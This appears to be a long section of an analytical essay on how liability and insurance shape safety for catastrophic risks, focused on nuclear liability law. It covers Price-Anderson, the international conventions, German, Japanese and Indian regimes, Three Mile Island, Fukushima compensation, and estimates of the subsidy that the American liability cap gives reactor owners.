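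Car insurance provides evidence in the other direction. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) compared American states from 1970 to 1998, when many made insurance compulsory or limited drivers' liability. They concluded that wider insurance led to more traffic deaths, and estimated that "no-fault" laws, which reduce what a careless driver owes, raised deaths by about 6%. Car insurers in those years knew a driver's age and record but could not see how he drove from day to day, so the result is what the theory predicts for an insurer that observes little.

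Liability can also change which firms do the dangerous work. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, estimated that efforts to escape liability increased the number of small companies in the United States by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980. They studied liability, not insurance, but the finding supports tying an insurance requirement to the activity. If every firm that handles a dangerous chemical must carry the same cover, a company can no longer avoid the cost by moving the work to a small firm with few assets.

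### Accidents with no claims record

An insurer of rare catastrophes can't learn from claims the way the tank insurers could. As in the backup-pump example, a decade without an accident reveals little about one firm's care, and covering a few more firms doesn't help much. If five firms each have a 0.4% chance of an accident a year, there is an 82% chance that none of them has one in ten years. If each firm's yearly chance is 1%, there is still a 61% chance. A researcher would find it equally hard to tell whether insurance had made the firms safer.

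The insurer would have to set its premium by inspecting precautions and estimating how much each one reduces the risk, as nuclear insurers do. The tank study suggests that firms respond when an insurer charges more for a visible weakness. That would prevent catastrophes only if the insurer picked the right weaknesses, and none of these four studies tests whether insurers do. Trout expects insurers to try harder with catastrophic risks than with ordinary ones, because one loss could be enormous and they can't rely on many small, predictable claims. But they can instead protect themselves by excluding the risk. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, insurers quickly restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it, and the government had to step in.

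## How do nuclear liability laws divide the cost of an accident?

Most nuclear liability laws make a plant's operator pay for an accident even if the operator wasn't careless, require it to carry insurance, and limit how much it can owe. Other reactor owners or the state may then pay part of the cost above that limit. Countries differ mainly in how much the operator, other reactor owners and the state each pay, and a few set no limit on what the operator owes.

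### Why Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act

Congress first planned nuclear power as a government monopoly, then opened it to private companies in 1954. The companies hesitated because a major accident could cost far more than they or their insurers could absorb. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1978 review of this history, industry representatives told Congress that they would leave the field unless it limited their liability. The industry and its regulator were confident that such an accident would not happen, but nobody could rule it out.

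The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 was meant to protect the public and encourage the industry. Reactor owners had to buy as much liability insurance as they could get, which was then about $60 million. The federal government promised to pay the next $500 million, and nobody owed anything beyond that. In return, owners paid the government a yearly fee of $30 for each megawatt of heat a reactor could produce. The owner of a 3,000-megawatt reactor would have paid $90,000 a year for $500 million of coverage, regardless of how well they ran it.

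In 1975 Congress began moving the cost from taxpayers to the industry. It required the owner of every large reactor to pay up to $5 million per reactor after an accident at any of them. Insurers call this kind of charge a retrospective premium.

| Year | Private insurance | Reactor owners | Federal government | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | none | $500 million | $560 million |
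| 1978 | $140 million | $315 million | $105 million | $560 million |
| 2026 | $500 million | $15.8 billion | no fixed amount | $16.3 billion |

The 1975 law let the cap rise once insurance and premiums together exceeded $560 million. After that, the government no longer had to cover a layer of the damages from accidents at large reactors. Congress raised the maximum premium to $63 million per reactor in 1988 and $95.8 million in 2005, and the regulator adjusts it for inflation at least every five years.

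Congress has always set an expiry date on the authority to cover new reactors. In March 2024 it extended the authority by 40 years, to December 31, 2065. If it lapsed, reactors that already have cover would keep it for as long as they operate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

### The two layers today

The first layer is a $500 million insurance policy for each site, however many reactors it has. The law requires large plants to carry as much private insurance as they can get on reasonable terms, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recently raised the amount from $450 million. A single pool of insurers sells these policies. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.2% of the policy limit, according to the commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

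The second layer comes from the reactor owners. The Code of Federal Regulations (2026) sets the maximum premium at $158,026,000 per reactor for each accident, with no more than $24,714,000 due in any one year. If claims and legal costs exceed both layers, each owner also pays a surcharge of up to 5%, which brings the total to $165.9 million per reactor. The pool includes 95 reactors, of which 94 are operating and one, in California, is closed. Together, their owners could owe about $15.8 billion.

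The cap therefore rises or falls by $165.9 million whenever a large reactor joins or leaves the pool, regardless of how much harm an accident might do.

Owners have to prove every year that they could pay, for example with a bond, a letter of credit or accounts that show enough cash flow. If an owner fails to pay after an accident, the Commission can pay on its behalf, place a lien on all its property, and suspend or revoke its licence. These rules deal with the judgment-proof problem more directly than a court judgment would, because the regulator checks beforehand that owners can pay.

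The owner of the damaged reactor pays the same premium per reactor as every other owner. For each dollar of harm between $500 million and the cap, a company with one reactor pays about one cent, whether the accident happened at its own plant or another company's. A company with 20 reactors pays about 21 cents. The second layer alone therefore gives a small owner little financial reason to protect its neighbours, though it gives all owners some reason to care how the others run their plants. A careless owner also risks losing its reactor and its licence.

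### A $50 billion accident

Suppose an accident at one large American reactor does $50 billion of harm to the public, and courts uphold claims for all of it.

| Who pays | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| The site's insurers | $0.50 billion | From the first days, starting with emergency help |
| Owners of 95 reactors, through premiums | $15.01 billion | At most about $2.3 billion a year |
| The same owners, through the surcharge | $0.75 billion | Once claims and costs exceed the first two layers |
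| Nobody, unless Congress acts | $33.74 billion | The law sets no payment date |

Under the yearly limit, the owners would not finish paying until the seventh year. If valid claims came in faster than their payments, the Commission would have to ask Congress for money or, with its approval, borrow from the Treasury. Later premiums would repay the advance with interest.

Victims may also have to wait for payment, because once a court finds that claims could exceed the cap, payments beyond 15% of the cap, about $2.4 billion, need its approval. A plan for distributing the rest must reserve money for illnesses that may appear only years later. The cap also includes court-approved legal costs, so victims receive somewhat less than $16.3 billion.

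The U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* commits Congress to take whatever action it finds necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation to the public" for harm above the cap. The President has 90 days after the court's finding to send Congress an estimate of the shortfall, possible sources of money and at least one compensation plan. The statute expressly allows Congress to tax reactor owners to cover the shortfall, so an owner's cost may not end at the cap. But Congress has set no money aside, and it could reject every plan, leaving victims to bear about two-thirds of the loss. They could not claim on their own property insurance either, because American policies exclude nuclear accidents.

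The cap depends on how many reactors are involved. The Congressional Research Service calculates that simultaneous releases from three reactors at one site, as happened at Fukushima in 2011, would raise the combined cap to $47.8 billion. The site's insurance would count only once toward that total, but the owners would pay three sets of premiums, or almost $500 million per reactor. The same $50 billion of harm would then leave only $2.2 billion above the cap for Congress to consider.

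### Small reactors and government contractors

The 1957 arrangement still applies to reactors that produce less than 100 megawatts of electricity. They stay out of the industry pool and carry between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, depending on their power and the number of people nearby. The government pays any further damages up to a cap of $560 million. A plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would need a single policy of at most $74 million. The 345-megawatt reactor that the company TerraPower has permission to build in Wyoming would need both layers, although it would produce less electricity than the six smaller reactors combined.

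U.S. law also counts several reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts each at one site as a single reactor if their combined capacity is no more than 1,300 megawatts. The operator of six 120-megawatt reactors at one site would owe up to $165.9 million after an accident, compared with up to $995.6 million for six full-sized reactors. These exceptions may matter more in the future, because about a dozen more reactors are planned or proposed in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), and many of the new designs are small.

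Companies that run nuclear facilities for the Department of Energy have a cap of $16.6 billion, and the government pays all of it. The Department can fine them for breaking safety rules, and their employees and directors can face criminal penalties for knowing and wilful violations. Here the state compensates the victims while penalties supply the contractor's reason to take care. (For non-profit contractors, the fines cannot exceed their management fee under the contract.)

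### Channelling

Channelling directs the claims from a nuclear accident, or their cost, to the operator, even if another company was at fault, such as the firm that designed the reactor or made a faulty valve.

Most countries use legal channelling, under which victims can sue only the operator, even if they can prove that a supplier's valve caused the accident. The United States uses economic channelling. Victims can sue the supplier under ordinary tort law, but the operator's insurance and the industry pool pay whatever the supplier owes, because the Price-Anderson Act covers anyone who may be liable for the accident, as well as the licence holder.

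Both methods save on insurance. Without channelling, the operator, the designer and dozens of suppliers might each buy a policy for the same accident, and insurers would have to divide the limited cover they are willing to sell among those policies. Channelling lets insurers put it all into one policy. It also means victims don't have to work out which company was to blame.

However, channelling liability to the operator means that suppliers are not liable to the public, which removes one reason for them to prevent harm. A supplier may still lose customers after an accident, and an operator can inspect what it buys or insist on a contract that makes the supplier share the cost. These substitutes for liability work less well if the operator would pay little of the cost itself or cannot detect a defect.

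### The waiver of defences

Price-Anderson imposes strict liability indirectly, by having reactor owners agree in advance to give up certain defences. Congress chose this approach in 1966 because it worried that state courts might require victims to prove negligence, but wanted to interfere with state law as little as possible.

The waiver applies only after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which means a severe release of radiation. The defendant then can't argue that it took proper care or that the victim was careless. It also can't argue that a claim is too late if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. This last waiver used to expire 20 years after the accident, and state time limits then applied. Congress removed the 20-year limit in 1988, which helps people who develop cancer decades later. After a smaller release, state law still determines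 whether victims must prove fault.

Since 1966, a single federal court has also been able to hear all the claims from a severe nuclear accident, and in 1988 Congress extended this to other nuclear accidents. If the claims were spread across several courts, the first people to win could use up the money before others discovered that they were ill.

### Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group

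In 1973 an environmental group, a labour union and 40 people living near two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas challenged the Act. A federal trial court ruled the Act unconstitutional. It found that the $560 million cap had no rational connection to the possible losses, encouraged irresponsibility about safety and gave victims nothing in return for the rights they lost. It also held that the Act unfairly put the cost on people hurt in an accident when all of society benefited from nuclear power.

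The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1978, with no justice dissenting. It held that the opponents could sue even though no accident had happened, because the plants would heat nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation, and the trial court had found that Duke probably could not complete and run them without the Act. The opponents therefore won the right to sue by using the industry's own argument for the cap, that private companies would not build reactors without one.

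The Court treated the cap as an economic regulation, which it would strike down only if Congress had acted arbitrarily or irrationally. It reasoned that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary because nobody could know how much an accident would cost. Congress had chosen $560 million as a starting point, on expert advice that larger claims were extremely unlikely, and had promised to act if they occurred.

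The Court also thought that victims received a fair substitute for ordinary lawsuits. The Act gave them an assured fund, a waiver of defences and an orderly way to share the money, whereas without it they might have had to prove fault and then discovered that the utility had run out of money. This argument is strong if the utility could not have paid $560 million itself, and the Court had serious reasons to doubt that it could. The argument is weaker for a company that could have paid more than the cap.

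On safety, the Court said that the cap did not weaken the licensing process, and that an accident would probably cost the utility more than anyone else and might bankrupt it. But a utility would face strict licensing and the loss of its reactor even without a cap, so neither point shows that it takes as much care when its liability is capped. Like the threat of closure, the prospect of losing the reactor also gives the owner little reason to limit harm outside the plant.

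The Court asked only whether Congress could reasonably have chosen the cap, so it did not need to settle how the cap affects safety. It also left open whether the Constitution would entitle victims to further compensation from the government after an accident.

### The treaties

Radiation crosses borders, so groups of countries have agreed by treaty which courts will hear claims and how much money must be available. Most Western European countries belong to the Paris Convention of 1960, while the Vienna Convention of 1963 is open to countries worldwide. Both use strict liability and legal channelling, require operators to hold insurance or other security, and normally send claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. The UK government's *Nuclear third party liability for advanced nuclear technologies* explains that liability limits encourage investment because operators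 can insure up to the limit.

The money can come in three tiers, as *Nuclear operator liability amounts and financial security limits* (2014) sets out. The operator pays first, then the state where the plant stands, and then the members of a treaty together. The Brussels Convention adds the second and third tiers for countries in the Paris system that choose to join it. Changes agreed in 2004 took effect on January 1, 2022 and raised the amounts considerably:

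- The operator must be liable for at least €700 million.
- The state provides up to €500 million more, which brings the total to €1.2 billion.
- The members together provide another €300 million, for a total of €1.5 billion.

Countries can require more than the minimum, and the revised Paris Convention lets them make the operator's liability unlimited. If a member required only the minimum, the three tiers would cover less than 4% of the $50 billion accident. The American system would cover about a third, largely because it can collect from the operators of 95 reactors.

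The 2004 changes also gave people up to 30 years to claim for personal injury, compared with generally ten before. British insurers would not fully cover the extra 20 years, so the government sells operators the missing cover. Operators took up €960 million of it in 2026, according to a summary of the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Correspondence from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2026). Because operators pay for this cover, the state acts as an insurer, but the terms still matter for safety if the charge does not reflect how careful each operator is.

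The original Vienna Convention set the minimum liability for an accident at only $5 million, defined by the price of gold in 1963. A 1997 revision raised the minimum to 300 million special drawing rights, an International Monetary Fund unit, which is somewhat more than $400 million. A state can make the operator liable for only half of that and provide the rest from public money. Many members have never joined the revision and are still bound by the original.

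The Convention on Supplementary Compensation, a separate treaty adopted in 1997, has been in force since 2015. It is open to members of the Paris and Vienna conventions and to other countries whose laws meet its standards. Each member must make 300 million SDRs available for an accident on its territory, and all members then contribute to a common fund, mainly in proportion to their nuclear capacity. The United States is a member under an exception that lets it keep economic channelling. The United Kingdom joined on January 1, 2026.

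The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the common fund would provide about $57 million for an American accident, roughly a tenth of one percent of the $50 billion. When an accident abroad requires an American contribution, the law makes nuclear suppliers pay it, under a formula that the Department of Energy was still working on in early 2025. A supplier could therefore have to contribute after an accident it had nothing to do with, even though channelling protects it from lawsuits.

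### Unlimited liability with limited insurance

Germany and Japan set no general cap on a nuclear operator's liability, but they require the operator to insure or otherwise guarantee only part of it.

German law divides the cost differently, although the country closed its last power reactors in 2023. It requires €2.5 billion in financial security for a nuclear power plant, according to the European Nuclear Society's *Liability for nuclear facilities*. This security can be insurance or another company's guarantee, and German utilities provided most of it by guaranteeing one another.

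Suppose a German operator with €10 billion in assets causes a €50 billion accident. Its security pays €2.5 billion and it loses its €10 billion, leaving €37.5 billion for the victims or the state to bear. Under the American rules, the owner of one reactor would owe only $165.9 million in damages, but victims would have about $16.3 billion to draw on. The German operator therefore has much more to lose than the American owner, even though less money is available to its victims. If the German operator had €20 billion in assets, unlimited liability would also provide more for victims than the American rules.

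Japan requires the operator of a large nuclear plant to have ¥120 billion of cover. The operator's liability is unlimited, so it also owes everything beyond that, though the government can help it pay if parliament agrees. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, compensation for people evacuated after Fukushima had passed ¥11 trillion by late 2025, more than 90 times the required cover. No private operator could easily pay that much, so in practice the operator pays what it can and the state decides what to do about the rest.

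Japanese law also excuses the operator from liability if an exceptionally grave natural disaster causes the accident. The revised Paris and Vienna conventions removed a similar exception. Removing it makes sense because an operator can choose where to build and how high to make its sea wall.

### India's change of course

India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 capped an operator's liability at 15 billion rupees, now about $170 million. After compensating victims, the operator could recover the money from a supplier if their contract allowed it, if someone had intended the damage, or if the supplier had provided defective equipment or substandard services. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* describes the suppliers' exposure as open-ended and calls it a key reason foreign reactor companies were reluctant to enter the market. The operator could not recover more than it had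 paid, but the Act did not rule out other tort claims, which made a supplier's total exposure harder to predict.

On December 20, 2025, the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act replaced the 2010 Act and ended the government's monopoly on nuclear power. Under the old law, an operator could recover from a supplier if a part was defective. Now it can recover only if a written contract provides for it or if someone intended the damage.

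The caps now depend on a reactor's size, measured by the heat it produces. Mondaq's *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill 2025* lists them as follows:

| Thermal power | Operator's cap |
|---|---|
| Above 3,600 megawatts | 30 billion rupees ($340 million) |
| Above 1,500 and up to 3,600 megawatts | 15 billion rupees ($170 million) |
| Above 750 and up to 1,500 megawatts | 7.5 billion rupees ($85 million) |
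| Above 150 and up to 750 megawatts | 3 billion rupees ($34 million) |
| Up to 150 megawatts | 1 billion rupees ($11 million) |

The highest cap doubled, but it applies only to the largest reactors. The cap fell for reactors of 1,500 megawatts or less, because the 2010 Act had set it at 15 billion rupees for all but the smallest reactors.

The government pays the difference between the operator's cap and 300 million SDRs. It is also responsible for accidents at its own plants and for those that follow a grave natural disaster or armed conflict, according to Down To Earth's *New nuclear law rewrites liability rules, opens private investment*. For one of the largest reactors, the government's share is less than $100 million, so an accident costing billions would exhaust it.

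Supporters expect the change to bring in foreign companies. CSIS's *Back in Play* argues that American firms can now compete to supply India with reactors, but that new nuclear plants are unlikely to be cheap enough for a boom. Critics object that suppliers are no longer liable for defective equipment. The Wire's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers* also argues that a clause keeping civil courts out of matters assigned to the new claims bodies ends the tort claims against operators that the 2010 Act had allowed.

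The rule on defective equipment mattered more for prevention than for compensation, because it let the operator recover money from a supplier but didn't change the amount victims were entitled to. Without the rule, a careless supplier has less to lose unless the operator negotiates a clause to replace it. An operator that cannot get such a clause now bears the whole capped amount, so it has more reason to check what it buys, but its liability for harm to the public is at most $340 million.

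### The laws compared

| Law | Who is liable | Fault needed? | Cap | Compulsory cover | Who bears the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, large reactors | Anyone responsible, but the operator's cover and the industry pool pay | No after a severe release; otherwise state law decides | About $16.3 billion | $500 million of insurance, plus up to $165.9 million per reactor in the pool | Victims, unless Congress acts |
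| Paris and Brussels, revised | Operator | No | Optional; at least €700 million | Up to the cap, or at least €700 million if there is none | States up to €1.5 billion in total, then the operator if it has no cap, then victims or the state |
| Vienna, revised | Operator | No | Optional; at least 300 million SDRs, half of which the state may cover | Up to the cap, or an amount the state sets if there is none | The operator if it has no cap, then victims or the state |
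| Supplementary Compensation | Operator, with an exception for the United States | No, with an exception for the United States | National law decides; at least 300 million SDRs must be available | National law decides | The common fund, then as national law provides |
| Germany | Operator | No | None in general | €2.5 billion | Operator, then victims or the state |
| Japan | Operator | No | None | ¥120 billion | Operator, with possible state help |
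| India, since 2025 | Operator | No | 1 to 30 billion rupees | Up to the cap for private operators | The state up to 300 million SDRs, then the common fund, then victims or the state |

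## Did capped nuclear liability weaken safety, and who has paid after accidents?

Private insurers paid the public's claims after Three Mile Island, while the Japanese state has financed nearly all the compensation after Fukushima. Neither accident tested a liability cap, because the damages in Pennsylvania stayed far below the cap and Japan had no cap. It is still unclear whether the American cap made reactor owners less careful. Economists have estimated what the cap is worth to owners and how they might respond to larger payments after an accident, but those estimates don't measure how safe the same plants would have been without a cap.

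### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, part of a reactor core melted at a plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The governor advised pregnant women and families with young children who lived nearby to leave. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return any they did not spend. Families returned several thousand dollars, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. The last litigation ended in 2003.

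The insurers paid about $71 million, including legal costs. This was about half of the $140 million of private cover then available, so the other reactor owners and the government owed nothing towards the claims. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), no American nuclear accident has done more damage to the public than private insurance could cover. The American Nuclear Society puts the insurers' payments for all nuclear claims in the Act's first 43 years at $151 million, so this accident accounts for almost half.

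InsuranceNewsNet's *In Quake's Wake, Revelations About Nuclear Insurance* reports that none of the money paid after the Three Mile Island accident went to claims for injury or death. That seems wrong, because the Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island settlements total $3.3 million* describes settlements with 19 people who said the accident had injured them, including about $1.1 million for a five-year-old boy. But a settlement does not prove that the accident caused an injury.

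The plant's owner, General Public Utilities, lost far more than the public did. Dubin and Rothwell report in *Preparing for the Improbable* (1987) that it arranged $412 million of credit to buy replacement electricity. State regulators let it charge customers for that electricity from May 1980, but not for the loan interest, and stopped it from earning a return on the plant. The cleanup was expected to cost $1 billion, about 14 times what the insurers paid the public. Customers did not have to contribute to it until the undamaged reactor at the site restarted in October 1985. Property insurers paid the owner $300 million, according to *Insurance coverage for nuclear accidents* (2016).

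The owner also sued the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, for $4 billion. They settled for rebates of up to $37 million on equipment and services over ten years, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court* (1983) reports. The rebates were worth less than 1% of the amount claimed.

### Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had unlimited liability, but the law required only ¥120 billion of cover for the plant.

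By August 24, 2026, TEPCO had received about ¥11.75 trillion to pay compensation, according to its disclosure that day, *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). Only ¥188.9 billion, less than 2%, came from an indemnity contract with the government, which covers earthquakes and tsunamis because private nuclear insurers exclude them. The other ¥11.56 trillion came as grants from a state-backed corporation set up after the accident. TEPCO requests more money whenever its payments to victims are about to exceed what it has received, and it had made 172 requests by then.

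The grants work like an interest-free loan. The government lends the corporation the money and covers the interest, and the corporation repays the government. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators pay the corporation a yearly contribution, and TEPCO pays an additional one that depends on its finances. The other operators can recover their contributions through electricity prices. Japan has in effect charged its nuclear industry a retrospective premium, but it decided to do so only after the accident.

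Repaying the grants TEPCO has already received will take decades. The company expects compensation to reach ¥13.67 trillion and forecast an ordinary profit of ¥168.3 billion for fiscal 2026, according to a summary of its business plan in Japan IR's *Tokyo Electric Power Company Holdings, Incorporated* (2026). If it paid that much every year and nobody else contributed, it would need almost 70 years to repay the grants. It must also pay to dismantle the reactors. The plan, which the government approved in January 2026, includes ¥3.1 trillion of cost cuts over ten years and about ¥200 billion in asset sales, as Jiji Press' *TEPCO to Cut 3.1-T.-Yen Costs over 10 Yrs under New Biz Plan* (2026) reports.

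Courts still hold only TEPCO liable. On September 2, 2026, an Osaka court ordered it to pay about ¥90 million to 103 evacuees, whether or not it had been negligent. According to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026), the judges followed a 2022 Supreme Court ruling and found the government not liable, because the accident might well have happened even if the government had used its regulatory powers.

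If Japan had capped TEPCO's liability at ¥120 billion, the state would probably have had to finance most of the compensation anyway. TEPCO's unlimited liability did not provide the money when victims needed it, but it gave the state a claim on the company's later profits. That claim has value only because the state kept TEPCO in business.

Keeping TEPCO in business also limited its owners' losses. The state-backed corporation bought a majority of the voting shares in 2012, so the earlier shareholders lost control and most of their investment, but TEPCO's shares still trade in Tokyo. A company that expects such a rescue, as in the earlier example, has less to lose than it would under the law alone. Whether TEPCO's managers expected one before 2011, and built a lower sea wall as a result, is speculation.

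### What the American cap is worth

Economists usually measure the subsidy in a cap as the extra premium an owner would pay if it had to insure against all the harm it might cause. Nobody sells that insurance, so they must estimate its price. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, calculated it from what insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the probability of a worst-case accident.

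The method fits a curve that gives the yearly probability of an accident of each size. Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000), set out the two conditions that the American curve has to meet. If *q* is the harm done by accidents at one reactor in a year, then

average of min(*q*, $160 million) = $280,000

probability that *q* ≥ $10 billion = 0.0000008.

The $280,000 is the part of the premium that pays for expected claims, after the insurer's expenses and profit. The curve's general shape, called log-logistic, comes from earlier research on how reactor failures escalate, and it treats very large accidents as rare but not negligible. The subsidy is the average yearly harm above the cap, calculated from this curve, plus a margin for the insurer's costs.

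Dubin and Rothwell misread the insurance policy, which pays the first $160 million of harm from any accident, however large. They assumed that it paid only for accidents that did less than $160 million of harm, so a $2 billion accident would have cost the insurer nothing. To explain the premium without the large accidents, they had to fit a curve in which other accidents were more frequent. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, found that the mistake inflated their estimate of the subsidy by a factor of between four and ten.

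In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office used a different method and reached a much lower estimate, described in its *Results and Implications of the Analysis*. The office took the probability of a deadly accident from an engineering study of the Surry plant in Virginia, and the number of injuries and the property damage from a model of a release near Philadelphia. It valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million.

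| Estimate | Cap | Subsidy per reactor (a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $560 million | $60 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell | $7 billion | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $560 million | $13.3 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $7 billion | $2.3 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | about $10 billion | $0.6 million |

Part of the difference comes from the cap, since a higher cap leaves less harm above it. The rest comes mostly from the mistake about the policy and from the source of each estimate's probabilities. Insurers have charged as if accidents were much more likely than engineers think. In their 1987 paper, Dubin and Rothwell calculated that the average premium implied a yearly chance of about 0.9% of a serious release, even assuming that 60% of the premium went on administration. That was at least thirty times the regulator's estimate.

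One paper on this gap, *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, concludes that the insurers' implied estimates are more accurate. But the premium is an imperfect measure of risk. A single pool sells all the policies, so no competitor forces the price down, and the pool later refunds part of the premium if claims are low. In 1983 it refunded 37% of the premiums it had collected in 1973.

The figures in the table are all imprecise. A $10 billion accident with a yearly probability of 0.0000008 adds only $8,000 a year to expected harm, so nearly all of Heyes and Liston-Heyes' estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. When they applied the method to a Canadian plant under ten assumptions about the worst case, the estimated subsidy ranged from C$0.67 million to C$208 million a year.

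The Congressional Budget Office's figures are inconsistent. It reports that an accident costing $500 billion would happen three times in 100 million years, which works out to an average of $15,000 a year, not the published $600,000. One of the published figures is probably a misprint. The agency warned against treating its result as a precise estimate and added that even a subsidy ten times as large would raise the cost of electricity from a new plant by only 1%.

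The Energy Information Administration relied on the uncorrected estimate in a 1992 study, according to the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an anti-nuclear group. The group itself kept citing the estimate, in 2001 dollars, after the correction had appeared.

A large subsidy doesn't necessarily mean that owners take much less care, because it measures the harm that other people expect to bear, which would exist even if every owner ran its plant perfectly. But a subsidy makes owning a reactor cheaper, so the cap may have affected how many reactors companies built more than how they ran them. Heyes and Liston-Heyes cite a New Brunswick Power vice-president who said in 1994 that his company would not have built its Point Lepreau plant without Canada's cap. He had an interest in keeping the cap, but his statement matches what American companies told Congress in the 1950s.

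### Would larger payments make owners more careful?

Dubin and Rothwell's 1987 paper comes closer to the question of safety. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to introduce better control-room displays, emergency procedures and response centres, but set no common deadline. An owner could save money by waiting, since the equipment was getting cheaper, but it ran a higher risk of an accident in the meantime. Dubin and Rothwell simulated how long a profit-maximising owner would wait.

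They assumed that each reactor had a 0.03% chance of an accident each year and that the new equipment would cut that risk by a tenth. The equipment cost $17 million at first, and half of that cost fell by 10% a year. They then varied the retrospective premium and assumed that owners could not pass it on to customers.

| Maximum premium per reactor | Wait if every owner pays the same | Wait if safer owners pay 30% less |
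|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 3.81 years | 3.64 years |
| $65 million | 3.58 years | 1.65 years |
| $105 million | 3.43 years | 0.54 years |

Raising the premium for everyone makes little difference. With a premium of $105 million, the equipment lowers an owner's expected payment after accidents at its own reactor by only about $3,000 a year. A 30% discount is worth far more because it applies after an accident at any reactor. An industry with 100 reactors has about a 3% chance of an accident each year, so the discount saves the owner about $950,000 a year on average.

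A Senate bill at the time would have let the Commission charge some owners less, depending on how hazardous their plants were. Congress instead chose a flat $63 million premium in 1988, which by Dubin and Rothwell's figures would have brought the new equipment forward by less than three months. With a 30% discount for safer plants, it would have come more than two years sooner.

The simulation assumes that the Commission can tell which plants are safer, and that managers weigh small changes in risk against cost. Peter Huber and Donnamarie McCarthy, writing in a utility industry journal, thought managers could not make such fine calculations. Dubin and Rothwell replied that managers can behave as if they did. They also found that companies whose plants had more equipment failures and operating errors installed the new displays sooner. That fits their theory, but inspectors may also have pressed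 those companies harder.

### Insurers that inspect

American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the required liability policies, sends engineers to inspect plants and adjusts its premiums for safety. In 1987 it rated each plant on its radiation exposure, regulatory record, significant events and containment. The rating could lower a plant's premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%. The average premium was about $800,000, so premiums for the best and worst plants differed by about $400,000 a year.

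The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticises the nuclear industry, argues in *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)* that an owner who spent $15 million on a filter to trap radiation would save nothing on its premium. The ratings suggest that premiums respond to safety, but the group is right that the savings are too small to pay for such equipment. If the same range applied to today's average premium of $1.1 million for a one-reactor site, moving from the worst rating to the best would save $550,000 a year. Even with that full saving, the filter would take 27 years to pay for itself, and one filter would hardly change the rating that much.

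The insurer also has little reason to lower premiums for precautions that would cut an accident's damage from $20 billion to $2 billion, since both amounts are far above its policy limit.

A second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, has more at risk inside the plant because it covers damage to the plant itself. It is a mutual, owned by the companies it insures. After Three Mile Island, the Commission began requiring this insurance because it feared that owners could not afford to clean up after an accident. Each site must now have at least $1.06 billion of it. The mutual also sells cover for the cost of replacement electricity. In the 1980s that policy paid nothing for the first 26 weeks and stopped after two years, so the owner still bore much of the loss from a long shutdown.

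This insurance creates some moral hazard of its own, but the mutual's members pay for one another's accidents, so they have a reason to insist on inspections. The mutual also considers how the industry's own inspectors rate each plant.

### Owners that watch each other

At their actual size, retrospective premiums give each owner very little financial interest in the safety of other plants. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that uses up the whole industry pool. An owner with one reactor could then owe $165.9 million because of a mistake at another owner's plant. Persuading that plant's owner to halve the risk would save the first owner only about $8,300 a year on average, which is less than one engineer's salary.

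The industry as a whole would save about $790,000 a year from the same improvement. Owners therefore have more reason to pay jointly for inspections than to watch each other separately, and they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to do this in 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The institute doesn't publish the grades but shares them with the companies' chief executives, who don't want their peers to see them at the bottom of the list.

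The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and credited it with much of the improvement in American reactor safety after 1979. His title refers to the owners' belief that one more serious accident could close the whole industry. That fear gives owners a much stronger reason to watch other plants than the retrospective premium does. Dubin and Rothwell put the cost of replacing an 850-megawatt reactor's electricity at $510 million a year in the 1980s, about three times the maximum premium per reactor today. By May 2012, Japan had shut all its reactors, including those of companies that had nothing to do with Fukushima.

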